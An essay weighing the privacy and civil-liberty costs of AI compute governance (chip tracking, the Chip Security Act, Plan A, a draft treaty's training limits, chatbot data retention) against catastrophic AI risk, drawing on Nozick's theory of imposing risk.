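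Chinese officials suspect that the United States would go further than tracking the location of chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. A year later, Beijing condemned the plan to put three chip measures into the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites the Chip Security Act and warns that Washington may monitor how exported chips are used throughout their lives.

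The Act's pings could not do that. But the suspicion has some basis. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American agents had secretly put location trackers in chip shipments they thought smugglers might divert.

The article in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, mainly argues for free trade. It says export controls have failed to slow Chinese AI and have encouraged China to make its own chips. It also argues that the Fourth Amendment requires the government to get either a warrant or the company's consent before tracking private shipments. It relies on *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Supreme Court ruled against police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS without a valid warrant. The article came out before the committee rewrote the bill, so it doesn't address the current version. On the political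 right, the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* supports the Act as a "measured approach".

The Fourth Amendment argument is stronger against the hidden trackers than against the Act. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence, and the government can openly attach conditions to it. Most of the tracked chips would also belong to foreign companies in foreign countries, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) that the amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's property abroad. However, agents chose particular shipments for the hidden trackers because they suspected a crime, as libertarians usually want, while the Act would cover every exporter, suspected or not.

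### From the chip's owner to the owner's customers

A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling it out, and location tracking won't detect this because the chip never moves. If tracking makes smuggling harder, renting becomes more attractive, and the government then wants to know who the customers are.

The US has already begun to regulate remote access to chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, arguing that companies could otherwise get round the export controls by using data centres in third countries. Chris McGuire, a former official on President Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. To comply with such a rule,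 a cloud company would have to find out who its customers are and where they are. It could do this without reading their work, but the monitoring would have moved from the people who hold chips to the people who use them.

The know-your-customer checks of January 2026, which Alexander describes, were already a step in this direction, because they extend to the buyers' own customers. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that the Trump administration also announced early in the year that it would permit some AI chip exports. These would carry a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way abroad, which raises money but reveals little about anyone.

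The identity checks can reveal much more. According to the analysis from Fudan University, US guidance on chip exports calls for a customer to prove that it was in business before October 2022, confirm where its money comes from, and show whether its ultimate owner has links to an embargoed country. The government can collect these facts about particular people and their finances on paper, without locating any chips. These forms are probably a greater concern for personal privacy than the pings.

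A voluntary tool can quickly become compulsory, as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software shows. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor how their chips were performing at different sites. A year later, when Huang was about to testify, the company said that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, although Congress had not yet passed any tracking law. The audits concern identity and location, but the software can already monitor performance, so an official who wanted to know how hard the chips were working might not need a new system.

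Others already have further uses in mind. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. That is closer to the shutdown powers in Plan A than to a location check. Rehman wants the chip register to be compulsory partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. Huizenga's amendment requires Commerce, when it considers stronger mechanisms, to examine ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips as well as tampering.

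But the bill has become milder since 2025. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* reported in July 2025 that the committee was replacing continuous location checks with periodic ones, though trade groups still called the requirements "burdensome". Later versions doubled the main deadline and turned a duty to require stronger mechanisms into an option. Rehman assumes that the chip industry's lobbying explains the longer deadlines. If so, chip companies weakened the tracking to protect their business, which also helped protect chip owners' privacy. People who rent chips or talk to chatbots can't count on the same protection, because a rule that exposed them might cost Nvidia very little.

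Much may therefore depend on whom the register counts as an "end-user", a term missing from the amendment's list of definitions. Existing export rules describe the end-user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item. That fits a cloud company better than its customers, who never receive the chip. But the remote-access rules give officials a reason to want a broader meaning. A libertarian willing to accept pings could reasonably ask Congress to write the narrower meaning into the law.

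## Can monitoring stay confined to large data centres?

Tracking AI chips exposes few people because few people own them. Whether that stays true depends on how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous AI. If it always takes a large data centre, an authority needs to watch only the companies and governments that can afford one. If people could one day build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, preventing it could mean watching everyone who owns a computer. AI would then resemble Bostrom's "easy nukes", which people could make at home from common materials.

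Monitoring may have to extend beyond large data centres well before dangerous AI can run on a laptop. *Introducing Plan A* points out that once university-grade hardware is enough for dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

### How quickly the requirement falls

Better hardware and better algorithms both lower the cost of training an AI to a given level of ability. Computing gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year, as Alexander noted in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and algorithms have improved faster. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite research suggesting that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

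Suppose that training a dangerous AI takes 100,000 H100s a few months. At $40,000 each, the chips cost $4 billion. If the cost fell ten-thousandfold, to $400,000, a university department might be able to afford it. If it fell a millionfold, to $4,000, the job would fit on a good desktop computer. The time this takes is:

years = log(total fall in cost) ÷ log(fall in cost per year)

If algorithms become three times as efficient and chips 30 per cent cheaper each year, the cost falls by a factor of 3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3, per year.

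| What keeps improving | Yearly fall in cost | Years until the chips cost $400,000 | Years until they cost $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and chips | 4.3-fold | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Chips only | 1.4-fold | 25.8 | 38.7 |

The example is only a rough guide, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI would take or whether past rates will continue. But it shows that algorithms matter much more than chips. It also shows a problem for Plan A, because the deal has to last from 2029 until 2040 in the AI Futures Project's scenario. If both trends continued at full speed, an AI that needed a $4 billion data centre when the governments signed would fit on a desktop before 2040. This is one reason Plan A favours making AIs more capable by adding chips rather than by finding new algorithms.

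Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed 7.2-fold by itself, which is nearly two years of average progress. A jump like that might give governments very little warning that their limits were becoming too loose, whereas steady progress would give them plenty. An approach other than today's deep learning might need far less computing power from the start.

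One commenter on Alexander's essay doubted that any of this mattered, because AIs from giant data centres would be too powerful for anything trained at home to compete with. That is reassuring about dangers such as hacking, where defenders with better AI can protect everyone else, but less so if a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to cause a catastrophe. The argument also assumes that the data centres' AI keeps improving. If an agreement froze AI at a fixed level, home computers would be closing the gap.

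### The evidence that training will stay in data centres

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the case for Plan A, estimate that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is currently in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare.

Ordinary devices are a poor substitute for data centres, even in huge numbers. Training requires constant communication between chips, so slow connections and small memories make each device much less useful than its raw speed suggests. Alexander reports that the largest successful decentralised training run, with chips in different places, reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, even with specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer hardware would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. Alexander can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting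 that many, and says it couldn't do so secretly.

Better algorithms would reduce that estimate over time. If they became three times more efficient each year, then after four years training the same model would take about 0.06 to 0.12 per cent of today's devices. The world has billions of phones, so this would still be millions of machines, and a secret project on that scale remains hard to imagine. The growth of consumer hardware adds less to the danger. Alexander expects its total computing power to double only by the mid-2030s, unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

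A government with a hidden stock of AI chips is a more realistic threat than a network of phones. One member of the Plan A team estimated a chance of around 10 per cent that a secret government project would build AI that matched the best human experts before 2040 and remain undetected. Even if the government had prepared skilfully, the project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The same person thought there was roughly a 50 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken by 2040, so on these figures ordinary politics is a greater danger than a secret project.

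The 10 per cent figure comes from a model that the team considers very uncertain. A critic argued that China would have good reason to sign the deal and cheat regardless, because the deal would still slow America down. The estimate also assumes that nobody finds a radically more efficient design. The team thinks such discoveries are rare, and notes that people have been thinking about brain-like AI for a long time without success. That is reasonable evidence that no such design will appear in the next few years, but weaker evidence that none will appear before 2040, which is how long the deal has to last.

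### What ordinary computers can already run

Running an AI takes far less hardware than training one. Since January, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That gap is similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other tasks that had made Anthropic's closed models so profitable.

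The best open models may need a server, but smaller ones are not far behind. Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

These figures show how quickly an ability can spread after somebody trains a model in a data centre and publishes it, not that anyone can train a leading model at home. If the danger is that a model will help someone make a pathogen, inspecting data centres does little good once that model is on thousands of private computers. This is the best safety argument for Plan A's ban on new open-weight models, because stopping a few companies from publishing them is much less intrusive than looking for copies afterwards.

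Scher and colleagues make a related argument for acting early. They say that once an AI exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as training, which would require "more invasive measures". They accept that many powerful models are already public and that stopping people from using them isn't feasible. They would limit only how much further training people could give these models.

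### Keeping consumer hardware weak

Plan A proposes responding to the growth of consumer hardware before it becomes dangerous. If production seemed likely to roughly double the current total computing power of consumer devices, governments could extend cap and trade to them, which would work like a tax. Governments could also have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they couldn't train AI, which would exempt those chips from the cap. Alexander expects any tax to be temporary. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop or have to give up an old one.

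This approach places a burden on everyone who buys a computer, though it doesn't require anyone to watch what people do on it. Several readers of Alexander's essay disliked the redesign more than the tax. One builds home computers from old server parts, which get cheaper each year, and feared having to register such a machine or losing it. The same reader avoids Nvidia's graphics cards because of restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, and didn't want a manufacturer or government deciding what a privately owned computer could do. Another reader replied that only a tiny share of the world's population would lose anything they cared about, which seems a small loss if human survival is really at risk.

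Other readers asked whether the redesign is possible. Training an AI and drawing a scene in a video game both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, so making chips slow at this work would harm graphics too. To slow only AI training, a chip would need some way to judge what its owner was doing, which begins to look like surveillance inside the machine. Defenders replied that AI chips are already built quite differently from gaming chips, and that the law often draws arbitrary lines. American food inspectors, for example, accept an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four.

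The difference between the chips may be smaller than the defenders suggest. One person who helped write a draft AI treaty said the gap between an H100 and the best consumer graphics cards is probably less than tenfold. If restricting people to gaming chips made training ten times more expensive, threefold yearly improvements in algorithms would cancel that increase in about two years. Restrictions would also reward anyone who designed a chip just below the legal limit. One reader expected regulators to respond by widening the rules until they covered almost every computer.

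### The limits in the draft treaty

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at Yudkowsky's institute would limit how many calculations, or "operations", a training run could use and how many chips anyone could keep outside monitored sites.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a new model | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance approval and monitoring, with methods from an official list |
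| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ | Ban |
| Owning a cluster of chips | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed outside monitored sites |
| Owning a cluster of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared and monitored sites |

These limits are low. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and the treaty would ban runs one-hundredth that size. DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would be illegal to train. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing AIs.

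The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, running efficiently, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with unmonitored hardware could therefore train a small model but could not practically train a forbidden one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would have to declare anything.

However, small companies and university laboratories could be affected. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay where they are under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. They think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and say the task may become quite difficult below 100. To enforce a limit of 16 chips, officials would need compulsory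 reports, sales records, interviews with technicians and sometimes a police investigation. The burden on a hobbyist is small, but this is much more than inspecting a few large data centres.

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and one after two and a half to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". They therefore want to stop the algorithms from improving.

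### Watching researchers instead of computers

The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on how to train AI outside monitored sites and how to design and make better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Countries would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

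Each country would create or empower an agency to stay in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in organisations that once did AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people are important to AI research. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and say many people believe that only hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If an important discovery could come from outside the companies, the authorities would have reason to watch a much larger group.

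For a libertarian, this is a serious drawback. Monitoring chips seemed attractive because it left people and ideas unmonitored, and the treaty would give up part of that advantage to avoid monitoring everyone's computer. The punishments could also be severe. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence, at humanity's expense, as a crime against humanity.

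They cite American precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The courts have never settled whether this violates the First Amendment. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The government also treated encryption as a military technology until 1996, but that precedent is less encouraging because people around the world learned to use it anyway.

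Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the centralised chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. Like Plan A, they argue that the present course carries a much greater risk of tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first obedient superintelligence. They say preventing superintelligence would give societies time to develop better ways to govern it. They add that governments already conduct extensive surveillance and restrict nuclear research, and that international control, narrow powers and transparency could reduce abuse.

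This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it leaves out most of how the safeguards would work. It is especially uncertain whether the powers would stay narrow, because the treaty is meant to adapt quickly. In an urgent case, the head of the international body could immediately tighten the limits on training, chips or research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless approved by the council overseeing the agreement, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either government could therefore block a permanent change, but a researcher whose work became illegal overnight would have no say. The treaty also has no fixed end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might last for decades.

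### Stopping progress before surveillance is the only option

In an online debate about banning AI data centres, one participant argued that governments need never choose between mass surveillance and dangerous home computers. If cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually force that choice, the participant said, governments could stop both trends well before then. They could use the time to develop computers that protect their owners' privacy but can't run dangerous programs. The participant thought this could put off the problem for a century or more.

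The participant compared these controls to those on nuclear technology. Computer scientists could do related work freely, but officials would visit anyone about to publish a way to halve the cost of training. AI chips that cost more than about $1,000 would run only programs that an approved authority had digitally signed. Phones and games consoles already work this way, and most owners don't mind. The participant was about 85 per cent confident that discouraging large industrial investment would be enough, without pursuing independent researchers.

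Others in the discussion doubted that the nuclear comparison favours such light controls. One pointed out that scientists can generally do and publish basic research on lasers that might one day make it easy to enrich uranium. As far as this person knew, the authorities step in only when someone tries to build a complete system. AI researchers can also test many ideas on small computers, and far more people would want to do this than to improve nuclear weapons. To stop them, governments might have to suppress publication much more widely.

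Another participant thought that within 10 to 15 years, people could probably train AIs better than today's best on equipment that would barely count as a data centre. They also noted that chips good at AI are useful for many other things, such as computer graphics, so a rule about signed programs would affect many businesses unrelated to AI. The comparison with phones is also weaker than it looks, because no law requires phones to work this way and people who dislike it can buy an unrestricted computer.

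The proposal is more convincing as a reason to act early than as a way to avoid coercion. Slowing algorithm research at a few dozen large companies would be much less intrusive than inspecting millions of homes, and public disapproval of AI research might help, as it does with nuclear weapons. But the plan depends on gradual progress. Its defender conceded that a sudden leap in efficiency could make it ineffective, and that guarding against one might justify giving up "substantial civil liberties", though only after governments had tried the milder controls.

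## Does inspecting AI workloads expose what people say to AI?

Monitoring confined to large data centres could still expose what people say to AI, because most of those conversations take place there. A chip registry would reveal nothing about someone who never owns an AI chip, but access to inference could reveal what that person asked a chatbot about a lump, a debt or a divorce.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is alarming because, if the plan's forecasts are right, people will use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so almost everything that matters will pass through inference. It compares government access to all of this with government access to every file on your computer, and questions whether oversight so universal has ever been justified. The comparison may be too mild, because people who draft a letter with a chatbot often also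 tell it their doubts and motives.

In the past, a state that collected this much text would have struggled to read it. *AI and Spying* (Schneier, 2026) cites a law article by Gregory Brazeal on how the high cost of human labour limited surveillance. AI removes most of that cost. At 10 cents per million tokens, the price Dwarkesh Patel assumed for analysing camera footage, it could read 1,000 words a day from each of 300 million people for about $15 million a year. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a powerful AI could search billions of conversations to "detect pockets of disloyalty forming, and stamp them out before they grow".

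Removing names from the conversations would give only limited protection. Barak cites work by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can identify the people behind anonymous text on a large scale. He worries most about governments watching their own citizens, because governments have unique power over them. But he notes that governments sometimes get around limits on surveillance by buying data from companies, so a record kept only by a company can still end up with the state.

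### What Plan A would keep private

The critic says Plan A would make nearly all inference physically accessible to governments as plaintext (unencrypted text) through taps on the data centres' optical cables. This describes what the equipment could do more than what its designers intend. Cankaya's taps, for example, would send inspectors only fingerprints of the text, but a government that secretly changed the taps could read everything.

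Plan A's main protection for users is zero data retention. The critic says the plan would divide the world's inference into three tiers and cap each one. The Plan A author who answered the post did not dispute the figures.

| What the data centre may store | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the three caps combined |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero data retention, for consumers) | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
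| Some of it ("probabilistic" zero data retention) | 100 million | 0.1% |
| Everything | 100 billion | 99.9% |

These are caps, not forecasts of use. At $40,000 each, 100 billion H100s would cost $4 quadrillion, more than 30 times the world's annual output. Even with much cheaper chips, the largest cap leaves room for many years of growth, so the table does not mean that data centres would store 99.9 per cent of conversations.

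The smallest cap allows one chip for every 80,000 people. If each chip could generate 3,000 tokens a second with a small model, everyone in the world could have about 2,400 words a day. That is enough for a few private questions, but not for an AI agent that works all day. The critic also says that only "comparatively stupid AIs" could run in this tier, so someone who wanted the best available advice about a lawsuit or an illness would have to give up the full guarantee.

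The critic does not explain how probabilistic retention would work, but the name suggests that data centres would keep a random sample of conversations. This would protect a single conversation much better than it would protect a person. If data centres kept 1 per cent, any one conversation would have a 99 per cent chance of being discarded, but a person who had 1,000 conversations a year would have about ten kept, and the chance that none were kept would be less than one in 20,000.

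Another participant in the discussion guessed that, under the rule, a data centre would store nothing if the AI was weak or if software judged the conversation unrelated to hazardous topics. Most private advice would then go unrecorded. However, the software would have to read every conversation to sort it, and whoever chose the list of topics would decide what the data centre kept.

### Whether anyone could enforce the promise

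The critic also complained that nothing in Plan A would make governments respect zero data retention. The author replied that most rival plans would be worse for privacy and that Plan A could allow far more zero-retention inference, but didn't say what would make governments comply.

More zero-retention inference would still help, because it would limit the damage if a government broke the promise. A government can obtain years of stored conversations with a single order, but if the provider has stored nothing, it can obtain only what people write after recording begins. People who learned of the recording could also become more careful.

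But offering zero data retention may weaken the plan more than the reply suggests. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the Plan A team relies on "inference monitoring" to stop a secret project from using the best legal AIs for forbidden research. A request to fix some code may look the same whether it comes from a game developer or from someone building a superintelligence, so a monitor would want to compare many requests over time. Zero data retention makes that difficult and conflicts with the random checks in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which depend on stored text. The plan could probably offer it easily for AIs too weak to help with AI research, but offering it for the strongest ones would raise the risk of missing a secret project, unless someone invented a better way to check.

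A technical guarantee would be more reliable than a promise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Privacy in an AI World Should be the Default Not a Feature* says that providers usually process requests as plaintext in their servers' memory, so they can read a request even if they never store it. The article argues that providers should build systems that let them tell users "[we] cannot see your data, even if we wanted to". One approach is to run the model in a sealed, encrypted part of the chip. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a signed statement of which software is running there. If that software has no way to save or forward the conversation, the provider would have to change it to start keeping records, and the device would detect the change.

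Plan A already has a rule that could support this. As Alexander describes it, data centres that train AIs must be able to prove what code they are running. Governments could extend that duty to services for the public, so users could check the privacy promise themselves. A government might still force the chip's manufacturer to sign a false statement. The method would also have to work alongside the inspectors' equipment, and Rodriguez and Cox list privacy-preserving auditing tools among the things engineers still need to build.

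A participant who was more sympathetic to Plan A expected competition to protect users. Companies could not offer more capable AIs than the plan allowed, so they would look for other selling points, such as privacy. Some might become about as trustworthy as Tinfoil, which already specialises in private AI. This is a reasonable hope, but if all the world's providers had to share the plan's 100,000 H100-equivalents of zero-retention inference, a company that won customers by offering privacy would soon run out of permitted capacity.

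### What AI companies already keep and read

AI companies already store and examine much of what people write. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when it detects a ChatGPT user planning to harm others, it sends the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. OpenAI said it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. That same month, Anthropic began asking its consumer users whether it could train AIs on their conversations. It said it would keep conversations for up to five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they refused.

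Businesses have usually been able to get stricter terms, including zero data retention, but this is changing for the most capable models. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was introducing a 30-day retention rule for business customers who wanted to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and thought it might lose business to competitors that did not adopt it. But it considered the rule essential because a skilled attacker can spread an attack over several requests that each look harmless.

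OpenAI agrees that the danger often appears only across several exchanges, but it is trying to avoid keeping readable records. According to Axios, it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests. Either the data stays on equipment the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted and the customer holds the keys. This is encouraging for anyone who wants both safety checks and privacy, but OpenAI designed the system for businesses and software developers, not for people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts, who are less able to negotiate terms.

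Like the tiers that the critic describes in Plan A, Anthropic's rule gives users less privacy as the AI becomes more capable. In both cases, nobody needs to know what people ask a weak AI because it can't do much harm, but a strong one might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so the provider wants a history of each customer's requests. A person who wants the best AI may therefore find it hard to get complete privacy too, with or without an international deal.

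Some providers also verify who their customers are. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check for organisations that wanted to build software with its most advanced models. Someone in the organisation had to show a government-issued identity document. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce misuse, and the check makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. But it also gives the company a verified name to attach to the requests, so an official who obtained the records would no longer need to work out who had written the requests.

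### When someone else wants the records

A copyright case shows how a company's records can be kept after they have served their original purpose. The *New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for training its models on their articles. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might contain evidence. For several months, OpenAI had to keep conversations that users had asked it to erase. The courts later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The research that Barak cites suggests that removing these details may not be enough to hide who wrote the conversations.

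None of those users were suspected of anything. The publishers wanted evidence that OpenAI happened to have, not details of the users' private lives. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had stored none of their data. This is good evidence that zero data retention protects customers while the provider honours it. The case also shows that a court order can override an ordinary promise to delete data later.

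In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in a shooting in Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. According to a report quoted by Alexander, some employees had seen the attacker's posts as a sign of possible real violence, but the company's leaders did not think they showed a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa to discuss their safety procedures and when they should report users to the police.

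A minister would understandably want a lower threshold after eight deaths, but it would apply to everyone, including people who write crime fiction or describe violent thoughts they will never act on. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A system that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 of the others would still flag about 100,000 innocent people. The police would have to investigate roughly 1,000 people to find each attacker. Human reviewers can reduce mistakes, but a company that fears blame for the next shooting has a strong reason to refer doubtful cases.

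### Whether existing monitoring weakens the objection

Alexander uses the Canadian case to argue against Plan A's critics. He suggests that the worst imaginable affront to freedom involving AI might be a system that monitors everyone's chats and reports them to the government "if you say anything wrong", and says this is already the status quo. He argues that only something like Plan A will ever end it, because the plan calls for zero data retention in consumer AIs.

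He is right that Plan A would not introduce the monitoring of conversations, and critics are wrong to compare it with a world of private chatbots. But his example doesn't quite fit his description, because OpenAI read the posts and chose not to report them. A company that sets a high threshold for reporting and sometimes stays silent is very different from a state that can read everything directly, although the Canadian government's reaction shows how company monitoring could move towards direct state access.

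His remedy is also weaker than he suggests. Zero data retention stops a provider from storing a conversation, but software can still scan it as it arrives and alert someone. OpenAI's new system is meant to combine safety monitoring with zero retention. A Plan A government could therefore keep its promise about storage and still have a company report people for what they type. Zero retention also doesn't require Plan A. Some businesses already have it, and a national privacy law could extend it to everyone without a deal with China.

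The critics have better evidence now than when the danger was hypothetical. OpenAI kept conversations for its own reasons, and then publishers wanted them for a lawsuit. It looked for violent users, and then a government wanted a say in whom it reported. Both episodes show that once somebody can read people's conversations, others soon find uses for them, some of them reasonable. Governments with their own access to conversations would probably find new uses for them too, though neither episode shows that officials would use Plan A's equipment to hunt dissidents.

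Plan A's ban on new open-weight models would also start to remove an option that people and companies now have if they distrust every provider. Another participant asked how likely such models were to remain available through the arrival of superintelligence anyway. The critic answered "pretty low", expecting governments to ban them too early, but saw no reason to stop fighting for them. The other participant agreed that losing them would be bad for privacy, but thought it unfair to treat the problem as specific to Plan A.

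Plan A's zero-retention tier would improve privacy for someone who now uses an ordinary ChatGPT account and is content with a fairly simple AI. But a law firm that now sends its clients' secrets to a leading model under a zero-retention agreement could lose that protection, because the tier is for consumers and excludes the most capable AIs.

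## How should the risk of tyranny be weighed against the risk of catastrophe?

A law firm that lost a private AI service under Plan A would be making a sacrifice to reduce a danger it did not create. Libertarians have long considered whether others may ask for such a sacrifice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked what people may do about someone whose actions might or might not harm them.

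### Nozick on imposing risk

Nozick pictures each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. An action that only risks crossing it is harder to judge. Society could ban the action, or allow it if the person who takes it compensates either those who end up harmed or everyone exposed to the risk.

Nozick suggests that if money can't make up for a death, the next best thing may be to pay everyone exposed to the risk. Nate Soares proposes this for AI in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, and points out that a strict libertarian could already send a very small bill for the risk that aeroplanes flying overhead will crash.

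The size of the bill depends on the estimated risk. Suppose everyone values their own life at $10 million, a typical figure in American cost-benefit analysis. A developer whose AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone would owe each person $100,000, or $800 trillion in all. That is nearly seven times the world's annual output, so the rule would in effect ban the AI. If the chance were one in a million, the bill would be $10 each, or $80 billion, a heavy tax that the largest AI companies might be able to pay.

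Nozick would ban some actions even if the person responsible could compensate the victims. He imagines a man who says he may break your arm next month, and will give you $2,000 if he does. The money might fully cover the injury, but you would still spend the month jumping at noises. Other people would be afraid too, and those he never attacked would get nothing. The argument is risky for a libertarian, because people also fear harmless things. Nozick therefore counts people's fear of an action only if the action threatens their rights.

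He also discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let each other impose "normal" risks of death, because everyone gains the same freedom. This fits driving well but not building superintelligence, because a few companies would impose the risk on eight billion people who will never impose a similar one in return.

Nozick's discussion of preventive war is the part of his argument that bears most directly on chip controls. Suppose a country is spinning a roulette wheel that has a 2.5 per cent chance of doing as much damage to its neighbour as a war would. Nozick says the neighbour may use force to stop it. But if the country is only building up its army, with the same chance that it will eventually attack, he says the neighbour may not strike, because the harm depends on a wrong decision that the country has not yet made.

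Nozick distinguishes acts that could lead to disaster without anyone making another bad decision from acts that are dangerous only if someone later makes one. Training an AI that might escape control is the first kind of act. Owning chips is more like the second, and most chip owners will never train such a system. The distinction therefore supports restraining dangerous training runs much more clearly than it supports licensing the ownership of chips.

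He considers the reply that the neighbour may be too weak to defend itself by the time the wrong decision comes. He thinks it is "not absurd" to make the neighbour wait anyway. Waiting is harder to accept for AI, because humanity could not recover from extinction as a country might from a war.

### What this would require of chip controls

Nozick uses "preventive restraint" to mean restricting people to lower the risk that they will violate others' rights. His examples include gun control and making someone report to an official once a week, so compulsory chip registration and inspections seem to count. He is suspicious of all such measures. If they are ever legitimate, he says, the people who gain security must compensate those they restrict.

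One of Nozick's examples is a driver with epilepsy, who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. If others ban this person from driving for their own safety, they should make up for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a factory owner they bar from using an especially dangerous process who has other ways to earn a living. To lock people up because they might commit crimes, the public would have to provide something like a guarded resort. Nozick uses the resort to show supporters of preventive detention what it would cost to do fairly, not to recommend building one, and he thinks the expense would discourage governments from using it.

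His argument suggests three tests for chip controls: how strong the evidence is, how narrow the controls are, and whether the people they restrict receive compensation.

Nozick can't say how strong the evidence must be, and he admits that he can hardly imagine a principled place to draw the line. A limit based on expected harm (the probability of the harm times its size) doesn't work for a theory in which stealing a penny violates someone's rights. But a supporter of controls should at least be able to explain how a particular kind of training could cause a disaster, not just suggest that chips might one day help someone do harm.

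The test of narrowness favours limits on the largest training runs over limits on who may own a small cluster. It also counts against Plan A's ban on open-weight models, since a published model usually does harm only if someone later decides to misuse it. A simple register of large chip holdings does better, because registering takes little more than paperwork and Nozick thinks minor requirements are easy to compensate people for.

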